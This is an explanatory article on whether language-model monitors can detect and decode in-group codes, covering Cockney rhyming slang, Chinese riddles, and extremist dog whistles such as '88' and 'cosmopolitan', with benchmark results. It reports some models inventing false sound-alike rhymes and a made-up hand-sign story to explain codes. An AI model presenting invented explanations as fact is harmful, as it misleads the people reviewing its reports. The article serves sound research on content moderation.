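# Can language models monitor in-group codes whose decoding key is never stated?

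## What is an in-group code, and where is its key?

An in-group code is ordinary-looking language that carries a second meaning for people who share some unstated knowledge, called the key. Smugglers, teenagers, political extremists and married couples all use such codes. The key may be a rhyme, a piece of the group's history or a private agreement between two people, and the people who use the code have no reason to write it down next to the message. That is a problem for anyone whose job is to read other people's messages. Organisations increasingly give that job to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A monitor is a language model that reads messages by people or other models to flag some of them.

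In an account for the Connected Learning Alliance (2010), danah boyd, who studies young people's use of social media, gives a small example. A girl named Carmen broke up with her boyfriend during a school trip. She wanted to post sad lyrics online, but her mother read her posts and was already nervous about the trip. So Carmen posted lyrics from Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". Her mother wrote to say that Carmen seemed happy. Her closest friends knew the film, in which men sing the song while hanging on crosses, and understood that she was miserable.

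### Argot, cant, dog whistles and ciphers

Argot is the special vocabulary of a group. Cant and cryptolect mean much the same thing, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Blow the Dog Whistle*, treat all three as synonyms, along with "doublespeak", "anti-language" and "secret language". They define cant as the jargon or language of a group, which the group often uses to exclude or mislead outsiders. Jargon can also exclude people unintentionally, as sailors' jargon does to people who don't sail. Thieves' argot can both name the things thieves need to talk about and keep their victims from understanding them.

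A dog whistle is an expression that means one thing to the general public and another, often hateful, to an in-group. To most people, the number 88 is an age or a bus route, but neo-Nazis use it to mean "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Outsiders who hear an unfamiliar word of in-group slang know they have missed something, but they can miss a dog whistle without realizing it because they already know an ordinary meaning for it.

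In-group codes differ from ciphers. Moving every letter of "meet at noon" three places along the alphabet gives "phhw dw qrrq". Anyone who intercepts this can see that somebody is hiding something, and one short rule decodes every message written this way. Carmen's lyric has neither property. It comes from a cheerful song and reads like one, and no procedure applied to its letters yields "I am miserable". Some in-group codes, such as rhyming slang, come closer to having a rule, but the reader still needs to know particular phrases as well.

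Xu and colleagues give three conditions for cant, which serve fairly well for in-group codes in general:

1. The coded expression and the thing it refers to both take the form of common natural text. Morse code, for instance, does not count.
2. The insiders share some information that outsiders do not have.
3. The cant is deceptive and stays undetected, so that outsiders do not set about decrypting it.

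The third condition looks too strict as a definition. A code that the police have noticed is still a code, and bystanders easily notice plenty of argot. The condition is better read as an aim that users of a code achieve to varying degrees. The second condition matters most, and most of what follows is about what that shared information is and whether an outsider can obtain it.

Xu and colleagues also distinguish codes by whom they have to fool. Earlier computational work dealt largely with coded names for public figures, which internet users invented to get past censors that were mostly programs matching text against fixed rules. A new spelling or a nickname will get past a word list. Xu and colleagues wanted codes that people made up under pressure to mislead other people, so they collected theirs from an online game in which opponents try to crack each other's clues. A language model is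 much better at interpreting text than a word list is, so the codes that ought to worry someone who runs a monitor are those that would also get past an attentive human.

### Common ground and the overhearer

The information in the second condition is usually called common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* follows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in defining it as the information that the parties to a conversation presume they share. People can have the same information without it being common ground. Suppose Barney and Fred have each learned that Betty will be in town tomorrow, but neither knows that the other has heard. Barney cannot make a sly remark that relies on the news and expect Fred to catch on. Carmen likewise needed to be able to count on her friends having seen the film, and they needed to see that she was counting on it.

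Speakers routinely rely on common ground without trying to be secretive. *Audience design in meaning and reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) gives an example in which Anne mentions to Pierre the man he met the day before. Pierre may have met several men that day, but he knows that Anne knows only about his meeting with Jacques, so she must mean Jacques. Someone who overheard them would understand every word but couldn't tell who the man was, because Anne designed the sentence for Pierre and relied on what he knew.

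The listener at the next table is an overhearer, someone who hears the words but was not the intended audience and cannot ask what they mean. The psychologist Herbert Clark divided overhearers into bystanders, whose presence the speakers know about, and eavesdroppers, who listen secretly or at a later time. Madureira and Schlangen (2024) set out this scheme in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* and argue that language models trained on other people's recorded conversations are overhearers by design. A monitor is also an overhearer. It is an eavesdropper if the people it watches don't know about it, and a bystander they can plan around if they do.

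In "Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers" (1989), Schober and Clark tested how much worse overhearers understand a conversation than the person being addressed. They used a reference game, in which a describer and a matcher have the same set of abstract figures, and the describer has to explain which figure is which. Over several rounds, the pair settle on short nicknames for the figures. Schober and Clark had other people listen to these conversations and try to do the matcher's job. The overhearers did worse than the matchers, although they heard the same words, and those who started listening in the third round did worse than those who heard the whole game.

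Their explanation is that the matcher helps build the understanding, while the overhearer only receives the result. A matcher who is lost can say so, and the describer then tries a different description. They stop once both are satisfied, whether or not the overhearer has understood. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) later compared several ways a person might come to share a pair's references, and found that listening to an earlier conversation was no substitute for taking part in it.

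A pilot study by Madureira and Schlangen suggests that a transcript preserves little of this process. They took 90 moments from a game in which one player follows another's instructions to rebuild a picture. In half of them, the original player had asked for clarification. Three annotators saw the dialogue so far and the half-built picture, and decided whether they would ask. With the original player counted as a fourth judge, average agreement was 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample was tiny, and the annotators were judging when to ask, not what anything meant. Still, they had everything a monitor would have had, and they could barely tell where the player had felt unsure.

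In the experiments described so far, nobody was trying to keep the overhearer from understanding. In "Concealing One's Meaning from Overhearers" (1987), Clark and Schaefer asked pairs to do a reference task so that the partner would understand and a listener would not. The pairs only partly succeeded. According to *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, by Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, overhearers could often still identify what the pair were talking about.

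That is encouraging for monitors, though perhaps less so than it sounds, because Clark and Schaefer's overhearers knew that a pair was hiding something and roughly what kind of thing it was. Clark uses a separate term, disguisement, for deceiving an overhearer about what the speaker is telling the addressee, so that the overhearer accepts a wrong meaning. Carmen's mother is a victim of disguisement, so she had no reason to start guessing.

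Boyce and colleagues have since measured how well strangers can understand nicknames that other people made up together. They took transcripts from online reference games with 12 abstract figures and showed them to people who had not played. In one experiment, 60 participants read descriptions from a pool of 774 transcripts and picked the figure they thought the describer meant. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Descriptions from the sixth and last round tended to be only slightly harder to understand than those from the first, even though the players had several rounds of private history by then.

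The reason seems to be that people base nicknames on resemblances that others can see too. If a figure looks a bit like an ice skater, many pairs will call it something to do with skating, and a stranger who looks at the figure can make the same connection. Boyce and colleagues found that strangers did better with descriptions that were closer to what other players had said. They also tested CLIP, a vision-language model, which relates images to text. It chose correctly 31% of the time without further training and 55% after the researchers trained a small add-on to read its output. That is below the human level but far above chance, and CLIP is an old, small model by today's standards.

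*Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* reports work by the psychologist Jean Fox Tree, who found that overhearers understand more from a conversation between two people than from one person's monologue. A follow-up study traced the advantage to the number of perspectives. Two people tend to describe a figure in more than one way, and the overhearer may understand one of those descriptions. A monitor that reads a whole exchange should therefore do better than one that scores each message separately.

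### Four places where a key can be

The strangers in Boyce and colleagues' study could do well because part of the key was visible in the figures themselves. In other cases the key is elsewhere, and its location greatly affects a monitor's chances of success.

The easiest place to find a code's key is a published glossary. Outsiders have collected thieves' vocabulary for centuries, and researchers and campaign groups now do the same for dog whistles. Once somebody has printed the meaning of 88, anyone can look it up. A language model has probably read the glossary, or enough discussion of it, during training. But it may not know a reference that spread after it was trained. Xu and colleagues point to a clue in their game that relied on the "Dancing Pallbearers" meme, which spread after the release of the models they tested, and one of those models got the clue wrong.

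Other keys are unwritten, but a community reveals them in its public usage. Boyce and colleagues mention "rizz", teenage slang for charm, which baffled older people for a time. The word was never secret, and anybody who read a few hundred posts by teenagers could have worked out its meaning from context. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the knowledge that users of such a word share "communal common ground". Two people who recognise each other as paediatricians, for example, can assume they both know paediatric practice, even if they have never met. A community has to teach its newcomers somehow, and if it does so in public, a monitor can learn from the same material.

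Private shared history is harder for a monitor to access. The encyclopedia contrasts communal common ground with the kind that particular people build by going through events together. Anne and Pierre's Jacques is a key of this sort, and so is the bad holiday in 2009 that a couple still joke about. The monitor may process the joke many times without ever encountering an account of the holiday. It might still decode the joke if the words still partly resemble what they refer to, as with the ice skater, or if one of the couple reveals the story in a remark.

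The hardest codes to decode are those set by secret agreement. Suppose two people decide on Monday that "the printer is out of toner" will mean that the auditors have arrived. Nothing in the language or the world connects toner with auditors, so even a reader who knows English and office life perfectly can't work out the meaning from that knowledge. The code is vulnerable while the two are agreeing on it. An essay from Santa Clara University on privacy and linguistic creativity observes that people who invent a code first need some privacy in which to settle what the old words will now mean. It adds that everyone who knows the code has to be careful with it. A monitor has the key if it reads the channel where the two made their agreement. If they met in a car park instead, its only evidence is that they mention toner shortages unusually often.

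The key to a real code is sometimes split between these places, and it can move from one to another. Carmen's key had two pieces. One was the famous film, and any large language model can describe what happens while the men sing. The other was her break-up, which was private. A monitor with only the first piece could recognize that the song can be ironic, but that is true nearly every time anyone quotes it, so the monitor still couldn't tell whether Carmen was sad. A key can move when a phrase that began as a secret agreement spreads through a community. Once enough members use it in public, somebody will write down what it means. By the time Oxford University Press made "rizz" its word of the year in 2023, parents could look it up. A group that wants to stay hidden then has to find a new word, and the monitor won't have the key to it.

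### What a monitor may have to do, and how to score it

Researchers who report that a model "understands" coded language may have tested quite different abilities. From roughly the easiest to the hardest, these are:

1. Recalling a listed meaning. The model gets a term and a group, and says what the term means there. This is a test of memory.
2. Telling coded from literal use of a known term. A username that ends in 88 may belong to a neo-Nazi or to somebody born in 1988, and the model has to decide from the rest of the profile.
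3. Detecting a code in a sentence. Nobody points to a term. The model reads the message and judges whether any of it carries a second meaning.
4. Decoding it, that is, stating what the coded expression means.
5. Noticing a code that nobody has listed, in traffic where there may well be no code at all.

The order is only approximate, since a reader may be able to detect a code without decoding it, or decode it without being able to detect it unprompted. An investigator who sees the ninth message about toner in a week may be sure that it is code but have no idea what it means. Carmen's mother might have decoded the lyric immediately if someone had told her that there was anything to decode. Boyce and colleagues' participants knew that each description referred to one of 12 figures on the screen, so they never had to detect anything, and they could reach the right answer by elimination. Their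 62% result therefore measures decoding from a short list of options, and it doesn't show how many of them would have noticed a code in a large amount of ordinary chat.

When a monitor sorts messages into coded and innocent, researchers mostly report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are coded, and recall is the share of coded messages that the monitor flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are coded, and the monitor flags 15 of them along with 15 innocent messages. Its precision is 15/30, or 50%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent messages that it flags, is 15/980, or about 1.5%.

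F1 combines precision and recall into one number by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60. The ordinary average is close, at 0.625, but the two measures differ widely when precision or recall is very low. A monitor that flags all 1,000 messages has a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%. Its ordinary average is a misleadingly high 0.51, while its F1 is about 0.04. Plain accuracy would be even more misleading, because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 980 of the 1,000 messages correctly.

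## How does elided rhyming slang work, and can a model recover the missing rhyme?

Rhyming slang is the best-known part of Cockney, the speech of working-class East London. It hides a word in three steps:

1. Choose the word to hide, such as "look".
2. Find a familiar phrase whose last word rhymes with it, such as "butcher's hook".
3. Drop the rhyming word, which leaves "butcher's".

To "have a butcher's" therefore means to have a look. The third step is elision, in which the speaker drops part of the phrase, and it hides the meaning more than the other steps do. A listener who hears "apples and pears" for "stairs" may notice the rhyme, but "apples" alone has no connection to stairs in sound or sense. According to Zoltán's *Peculiarities of Cockney Rhyming Slang*, convention decides which phrases speakers shorten. They always call the newspaper *The Sun* the "currant bun", never just the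 "currant". Shortening can also make a term ambiguous. "Brass" may stand for "facts" (brass tacks), "hand" (brass band) or a prostitute (brass nail, which rhymes with the older slang word "tail").

Speakers sometimes repeat the process on the shortened word. Zoltán traces one chain from "arse", which rhymes with "bottle and glass". Speakers cut that to "bottle", rhymed "bottle" with "Aristotle", and cut "Aristotle" to "Aris", as in "I just fell on my Aris". Some then rhymed "Aris" with "plaster of Paris" and cut that to "plaster". A listener working back from "plaster" would have to guess three phrases in a row.

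That chain also depends on accent, since "arse" and "glass" rhyme for a Londoner but not for most Americans. A clearer example from the London Museum is "Joanna" for "piano", which rhymes only if you say "pianna". A reader who knows only the standard pronunciation might think of the right word and reject it because it doesn't seem to rhyme.

### Was it meant to be secret?

Nobody knows exactly when or why Londoners started using rhyming slang. John Camden Hotten's 1859 dictionary included the first known glossary of it and dated its beginnings to twelve or fifteen years earlier. He described it as using words that "rhyme with other words intended to be kept secret". Ashley, in the 1970s essay *Rhyme and Reason*, also thinks it very likely began as a way to stop outsiders and the authorities from understanding what they overheard.

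Others are less sure. Thorne, in *Rhyming slang is brown bread*, calls the story of a secret language for street traders and hustlers unproven, and Zoltán allows that it may simply have been a word game that caught on. The vocabulary gives some support to the word-game explanation. Much of it covers socks, hats, tea and stairs, which thieves have no need to disguise, and a good deal of the rest lets people say rude words politely. But some terms would be useful to people with something to hide. The London Museum lists "Gary", which ravers used for a pill, from the footballer Gary Ablett, whose surname rhymes with "tablet".

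Even if the slang was meant to be secret, Hotten's glossary had published the key within about fifteen years, yet many people still can't use it. In a 2012 London Museum survey, only 20% of respondents knew that "rabbit and pork" means "talk". Even people who use the slang may not know how it works. Ashley notes that many say "boracic" for "broke" without knowing that it comes from "boracic lint", which rhymes with "skint". They learned its meaning as they would any other word's, without needing the rhyme.

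### Working out "butcher's"

Suppose a reader who doesn't know the expression sees the sentence "She held up the photo so that I could have a butcher's." A possessive normally has a noun after it, which suggests that something is missing. If the reader suspects rhyming slang, they can list words that would make sense in the slot, such as "look", "peek", "glance", "gander" or "laugh", then list phrases that begin with "butcher's" and look for a rhyme between the two lists.

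| Phrase | Some words that rhyme with its ending | Any that fit the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| butcher's hook | book, cook, crook, look | look |
| butcher's block | clock, lock, rock, sock | none |
| butcher's knife | life, strife, wife | none |
| butcher's shop | cop, drop, mop, pop | none |
| butcher's slab | cab, crab, stab | none |
| butcher's apron | hardly anything | none |

The sentence alone allows at least five answers, and the phrases alone allow dozens. Put together, they leave only "look".

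The sentence "Have a butcher's at this crossword" gives useful clues to the meaning, though it would also permit "stab", from "butcher's slab", since having a stab at something means trying it. Other terms come with far fewer clues. Zoltán explains that "kettle" means a watch because "kettle and hob" rhymes with "fob", the small pocket that held a gentleman's watch. "He sold me a kettle" is an ordinary sentence, so nothing prompts the reader to look for a missing rhyme. A reader who did look would need to know about a style of watch that went out of fashion after the First World War.

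The method also assumes that the phrase is public. Anybody can find out who Gary Ablett was. If a group rhymed on the name of a mutual friend, an outsider who knew the rule still couldn't complete the phrase.

### Reconstruction and lookup

Working through the lists is reconstruction, whereas lookup means recalling that "butcher's" stands for "look" because somebody has said so. Explanations of "have a butcher's" are common on the web, so a language model that gets it right has probably just remembered it. When a speaker coins a new phrase, a monitor can't look it up but might still be able to reconstruct its meaning.

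There seems to be no published test of language models on rhyming slang, whether traditional or newly coined. The closest parallel is a study of *xiehouyu*, Chinese riddles whose answer the speaker usually leaves unsaid. If someone says "Confucius moving house", the listener should think "nothing but books", because a scholar owns little else. "Book" and "lose" are both pronounced *shū*, so the remark means that somebody keeps losing. As with "butcher's", the listener has to supply the missing words and then use their sound to find the intended meaning.

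Hu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, took 900 of these riddles from a dictionary, had linguistics students write new ones, and kept 243 of the new ones. All the new riddles relied on words that sound alike. Models and more than 100 native speakers chose the intended meaning of each riddle from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table compares the new riddles with dictionary riddles of the same type that people found unfamiliar.

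| | Unfamiliar dictionary riddles | New riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| MiniMax-m2.5 | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 72.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 85.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 92.6% |

People did about equally well on both sets, so the new riddles can't have been much harder. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31 points lower on the new riddles, which suggests it had memorised many of the dictionary answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored no lower on the new riddles, and beat the native speakers on them by 24 points. This is the best evidence so far that a model can do something like the "butcher's" inference on material it has never seen.

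The result isn't conclusive, because the students wrote most of the new riddles by taking a pun from an existing riddle and building another riddle around it. Only 56 of the 312 riddles they originally wrote did not borrow a pun this way, so at least 187 of the 243 in the test reused an old one. A system that had memorised the old riddle would already have the pair of sound-alike words.

Hu and colleagues also asked three older models to explain riddles. On the new riddles, human raters judged that DeepSeek-R1 named the right sound-alike word 85% of the time, while Qwen-max and Kimi-k2 did so 67.5% of the time. When the models couldn't find a sound-alike, they sometimes made one up and claimed that the words sounded the same in some dialect. If a monitor did this, a person checking its report might not be able to tell an invented dialect rhyme from a real one like "Joanna".

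Choosing from four options is also much easier for models than stating a word's meaning. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on Korean words and recorded when each word first appeared, to separate words that predate a model's training data from newer ones. On the newer words, the 13 proprietary models averaged 83.3% when choosing the word that fitted a sentence. They could define only 31.2% of the words when shown each in a sentence, and 11.1% from the word alone. The hardest vocabulary was colloquial, and half of it was blends and abbreviations, which drop parts of the words they come from. For example, *gapbunssa*, a sudden awkward silence, keeps one syllable from each of three words. Elision therefore seems to be hard for models in general, though one example sentence helps a good deal.

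A model may also give the right meaning for a coinage without recovering the phrase it came from. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Chinese expressions that replace the characters of a phrase with others that sound similar. One reads literally as "rain woman no melon" and stands for "none of your business". Given an example sentence, the best model restored the original phrase 69% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 57% of the time. When models failed, they often gave a different phrase with the same meaning. Similarly, a Londoner can use "boracic" correctly without having heard of boracic lint. The meaning is enough for a monitor to interpret that one message, but if the model got it by lookup, it won't help much with the next coinage.

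### What slang benchmarks measure

Work on English slang is less informative about reconstruction than it might seem. Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *Far Out*, collected 377 examples of Australian and Indian slang from the web and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write another 1,492. They removed the slang expression from each example and gave seven models three tasks. The models' average accuracy was 0.02 when they filled the gap freely. Telling them to use slang from the right country raised it to 0.04, though the researchers tried this on only four of the models. When the models chose from four options, their average accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.25 for chance.

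The first two scores are very low, partly because the scoring rejects sensible answers. If you delete "far out" from "Far out, I can't believe how much that concert ticket cost!", "wow" fits but counts as wrong. Dilsiz and colleagues reviewed 120 of one model's worst answers and found that many kept the tone or topic and missed only the regional expression. The task tests whether a model can produce a particular piece of slang, whereas a monitor would see the slang and have to work out its meaning. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The free-fill scores were higher on the web examples than on the generated ones (0.04 against 0.01), possibly because the models had seen some of the web examples in training.

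An earlier benchmark comes closer to a monitor's job. *Toward Informal Language Processing* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used sentences from film subtitles. With no extra training, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.84 at judging whether a sentence contained slang, but only 0.64 at marking the slang word itself, partly because GPT models often ignored the labelling format. In most comparisons, models detected British slang more often than American slang, so these results give no sign that rhyming slang is harder to detect because it is British.

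### What models know about sound

To get from "hook" to "look", a model has to identify the rhyme, but models trained only on text have no recordings of speech to learn from. They also don't normally process words letter by letter, because software first splits the text into tokens, often whole words or chunks of words, without regard to pronunciation. "Hook" and "look" share most of their spelling, but other rhyming pairs, such as "pork" and "talk", do not.

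*Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could list all the end rhymes in 100 English poems. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 had F1 scores between 0.57 and 0.67. A simple program that learns which sounds recur at the ends of lines scored 0.86, about the level of agreement between two human experts. The language models missed rhymes with different spellings, such as "praise" and "days", and grouped words whose endings only look alike, such as "blue" and "alone".

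Still, models learn a good deal about pronunciation from text. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained simple classifiers (probes) to tell from a model's internal activity whether two words rhyme. They left out rhyming pairs with the same last three letters so that the probes couldn't simply match spellings. On ordinary text, the best probes were about 81% accurate (chance is 50%). Putting slashes between the letters, which forces the model to process them separately, raised the best result to about 85%.

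McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, found that a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, also uses this kind of information. They subtracted the direction for one vowel from a word's internal representation and added the direction for another. When asked for rhymes, the model then tended to give words with the new vowel.

So models may struggle partly because they have trouble using what they know. *P-CoT* (2025) proposes that models know a fair amount about sound but lack good strategies for applying it, and reports that guided prompting helps. All of these models are now old or small. A current model that reasons before answering can spell out each candidate's pronunciation and compare them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the new Chinese riddles would be hard to explain if it couldn't match words by sound.

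### A test on newly coined slang

A test of whether a model can recover the missing rhyme would need phrases that no glossary lists. People should write these phrases, because rhyming slang gives old words new meanings, and Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, found that GPT-4o and Llama-3 strongly prefer to invent new words instead.

The items could come in pairs of sentences that differ only in the slang word. In "I missed the last window and had to walk home", "window" stands for "train" because the full phrase is "window pane". In "I missed the last strawberry and had to walk home", "strawberry" stands for "tram" because the full phrase is "strawberry jam". "Bus" would make sense in both sentences but rhymes with neither phrase. A model that recovers the rhyme will switch from "train" to "tram", while one that relies only on the rest of the sentence has no reason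 to change its answer.

The same test should include old terms such as "butcher's", chosen so that people who don't know rhyming slang find them about as hard as the new ones. If a model does much better on the old terms, it is probably remembering them. A small gap is harder to interpret because a model can remember the old answers and also be able to work out new ones, as Hu and colleagues point out about their riddles. Removing the sentence around each term would help, because a model that remembers "butcher's" can still answer "look", but nobody can get from "window" to "train" without being told that someone missed it.

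Models should answer in their own words, giving the full phrase, the rhyme and the meaning, with a separate score for each. Some items should have rhymes with different spellings, some should rhyme only in a London accent, and some should need two passes. If scores fell only on the first two kinds, the likely cause would be poor knowledge of how words sound. A drop only on the two-pass items would suggest that the model has trouble keeping track of a longer chain. Judging by the Chinese riddles, the best current models would probably do well on the single-pass items, but how they would do on the two-pass items is unclear.

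All of this assumes someone has told the model to expect rhyming slang. A monitor gets no such warning, so half of the trials should omit it and mix the coded sentences with ordinary ones. "I missed the last strawberry" is odd enough that a model might look for another meaning. "She left her strawberry outside the shop" could be about a pram, but it also makes sense as a sentence about fruit.

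## Can models recognise and explain extremist dog whistles?

The sentence "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" makes sense without any hidden meaning. Most people take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly, but some antisemites use it to mean "Jewish". *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses the word as its main example of a dog whistle and includes it in a public glossary, so a monitor that misses this code has failed to apply a published key.

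### How a dog whistle protects the speaker

Mendelsohn and colleagues follow the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready, who think a dog whistle conveys both its literal content and a hint about what sort of person is speaking. Insiders notice both, so when somebody who sounds like a fellow antisemite complains about cosmopolitans, they work out that he means Jews. Outsiders notice only the literal content and hear a complaint about worldly people.

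The literal meaning also gives the speaker a defence. In a 2019 speech, the US senator Josh Hawley criticised a "cosmopolitan elite" for looking down on national feeling and religious faith. According to Mendelsohn and colleagues, many listeners would think he was talking about well-travelled people, while others would recognise an attack on Jews. The passage doesn't mention Jews and is consistent with both readings, so a speaker in Hawley's position can reject the accusation.

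A monitor that reads only the transcript has the same problem, and a better grasp of English won't help much. If the speaker's identity is part of the key, the monitor needs to know who is speaking and what else they have said. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) gives some evidence of this from tests of eight models. For some of the posts the models missed, their explanations included requests for more context. The dataset labelled these posts as antisemitic, but the researchers agreed that they would have needed more context too, so it seems harsh to count the misses as errors.

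A dog whistle stays deniable only as long as enough outsiders don't know the code. In 1988, a television advert supporting George Bush's presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black man who committed rape while on leave from a life sentence for murder. Critics soon called the advert racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the members of Congress using Horton's name that year were very conservative, but that more liberal members soon took it up, by which time it no longer worked as a dog whistle.

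### Why filters miss the second meaning

A keyword filter flags every message that contains a word on its list. If the list includes "cosmopolitan", the filter flags people discussing cocktails or city life, but if the word is left out, the filter misses antisemites who use it as a dog whistle. Adjusting the list can't solve this, because the word is spelled the same in both uses. Filters do better with slurs that have no innocent sense.

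Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, ran into this problem when they searched Reddit comments and US congressional speeches for terms from the glossary. They got about 7.1 million matches but could not yet tell which were coded. Antisemites use "Federal Reserve" as a dog whistle, for example, but members of Congress mention the central bank so often that the team dropped the term from its congressional data.

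A classifier that scores whole sentences can also underrate the toxicity of dog whistles. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested Perspective API, a Google tool that many websites used to score comments for toxicity. They made 7,665 sentences by filling the gap in 237 hateful sentence patterns with a dog whistle, a slur or an ordinary group name such as "Jewish". Perspective rated the sentences with dog whistles as less toxic than the others, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic.

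Perspective is designed to estimate how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, and most readers of an insult aimed at "cosmopolitans" wouldn't realise that it was about Jews. A monitor that predicts the general public's reaction will therefore miss messages that speakers have coded to hide their meaning from the public. Perspective also rated slurs as less toxic on average than ordinary group names, possibly because it didn't recognise some slurs as referring to a group. Google is now retiring the tool.

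### What GPT-3 knew

The glossary contains 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, with more than 1,000 variant forms. Mendelsohn and colleagues collected them from academic work, journalism, blogs and wikis, so the glossary covers codes that somebody has already exposed. As they point out, they are outsiders to nearly all of the groups involved, and insiders have little reason to check the entries or supply missing ones.

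They used it to test GPT-3, a language model from 2020, in two ways. In the first, GPT-3 had to say what a given term means. The researchers tried 480 terms and variants with 12 prompts each and checked all 5,760 answers by hand. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning only 8.5% of the time when the prompt neither defined "dog whistle" nor hinted at a secret. Adding the word "secretly" raised this to 29.6%, adding only a definition raised it to 43.7%, and adding both raised it to 54.3%. For 80.3% of the dog whistles, at least one answer was right. GPT-3 had evidently learned far more of these meanings than it gave when the prompt didn't tell it to expect a code.

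The results also varied a great deal with the target and the kind of term:

| Kind of dog whistle | Answers with the right hidden meaning |
|---|---|
| Islamophobic | 65.4% |
| Racist | 53.2% |
| Antisemitic | 46.2% |
| Transphobic | 22.9% |
| Name of a person or institution that stands for the group | 61.8% |
| Stereotype used as a name for the group | 49.7% |
| Arbitrary word used as a name for the group | 26.1% |

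"Cosmopolitan" depends on an old stereotype that Jews lack loyalty to their country, and a reader who knows the stereotype has some chance of guessing the meaning. Arbitrary labels give no such help. White supremacists on 4chan, for example, replaced slurs with the names of technology companies to get past moderation. This resembles two people agreeing that "toner" means auditors, except that other people later published the key. GPT-3 could hardly have worked out the 4chan codes from the words alone, so their meanings must have been in its training data.

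Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had seen less text from the communities that use the transphobic terms. Many of these terms were recent, and people often used emojis or put the terms in screen names and profiles instead of writing them in posts.

In the second test, GPT-3 had to list dog whistles itself. It named 153 of the 340, a recall of 45%. It found 69.4% of the terms that politicians might use in a speech, such as "family values", but only 12.9% of those from internet culture. Its precision averaged 66.8%, and the mistakes included conspiracy theories stated openly rather than in code.

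You would expect this pattern if GPT-3 had learned mostly from articles that expose dog whistles, because journalists and academics write a lot about politicians' language. Mendelsohn and colleagues thought this possible but couldn't rule out that GPT-3 had learned from extremists' own posts. They proposed testing whether a model can learn a term's hidden meaning from use alone, by controlling whether its training data ever explains the term.

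They also gave GPT-4 five real messages and asked it to find the dog whistle in each. It correctly explained "cosmopolitan elite". It did worse on "did you see Kyle?", in which "see Kyle" sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 concluded that the message was white supremacist, which was a fairly safe guess because the prompt had said the message contained a dog whistle. But it explained the message with an invented story about a hand sign. The models in Hu and colleagues' riddle study similarly invented sound-alikes when they couldn't find the real one.

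### Detecting a dog whistle without understanding it

Kruk and colleagues measured this gap between verdict and explanation on 100 sentences. Fifty contained a coded use of a one-word dog whistle. Of the other fifty, half used a glossary term innocently and half contained no such term. The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Mixtral, with 62 crowdworkers for comparison. The task was to say whether the sentence contained a dog whistle, then pick out the expression, then define it. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Zero-shot prompts contained no worked examples, and few-shot prompts contained a few.

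| | Crowdworkers | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, few-shot | Gemini, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a dog whistle present? | 64.8 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 88.3 |
| Which expression is it? | 33.6 | 48.0 | 68.2 | 76.0 |
| What does it mean? | 29.7 | 37.1 | 61.9 | 73.5 |

Zero-shot GPT-4 does well when asked only whether a dog whistle is present, but its score falls by almost 38 points when it has to say which expression is coded, and by another 11 when it has to define it. Models often judged correctly that a sentence contained a dog whistle but then picked out a provocative phrase that wasn't coded. In a trial run used to choose the prompt, GPT-3.5 found nothing 8% of the time, picked the wrong expression 19% of the time, and found the right expression but got its meaning wrong 22% of the time. It was fully correct in the remaining 51% of cases.

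This suggests that some of the success at the first stage came from hostile tone. People who use dog whistles are often openly hostile as well, and a model can detect that hostility without decoding the dog whistle. A flag raised for the wrong reason may still be useful if a person reviews it, but the explanation will mislead the reviewer. The monitor will also probably miss a dog whistle such as "cosmopolitans" when it appears in a calm, polite sentence.

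GPT-4's drop may be partly due to the wording of the prompt, which the researchers had tuned on GPT-3.5. When neither model was given worked examples, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at both of the later stages (56.3 against 48.0, and 46.7 against 37.1). Adding a few examples raised GPT-4's score for definitions by almost 25 points. Every model's score still dropped from stage to stage, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the prompt.

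It is also not very impressive that the models beat the crowdworkers, who were members of the general public, because dog whistles are meant to escape the general public's notice. The crowdworkers did have an easier task in one way, since they chose terms and definitions from seven options, one of which was "not sure". Comparing the models with extremists or with people who study them would better show how good the models were, but Kruk and colleagues leave the comparison with experts to future work.

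### Giving the model the key

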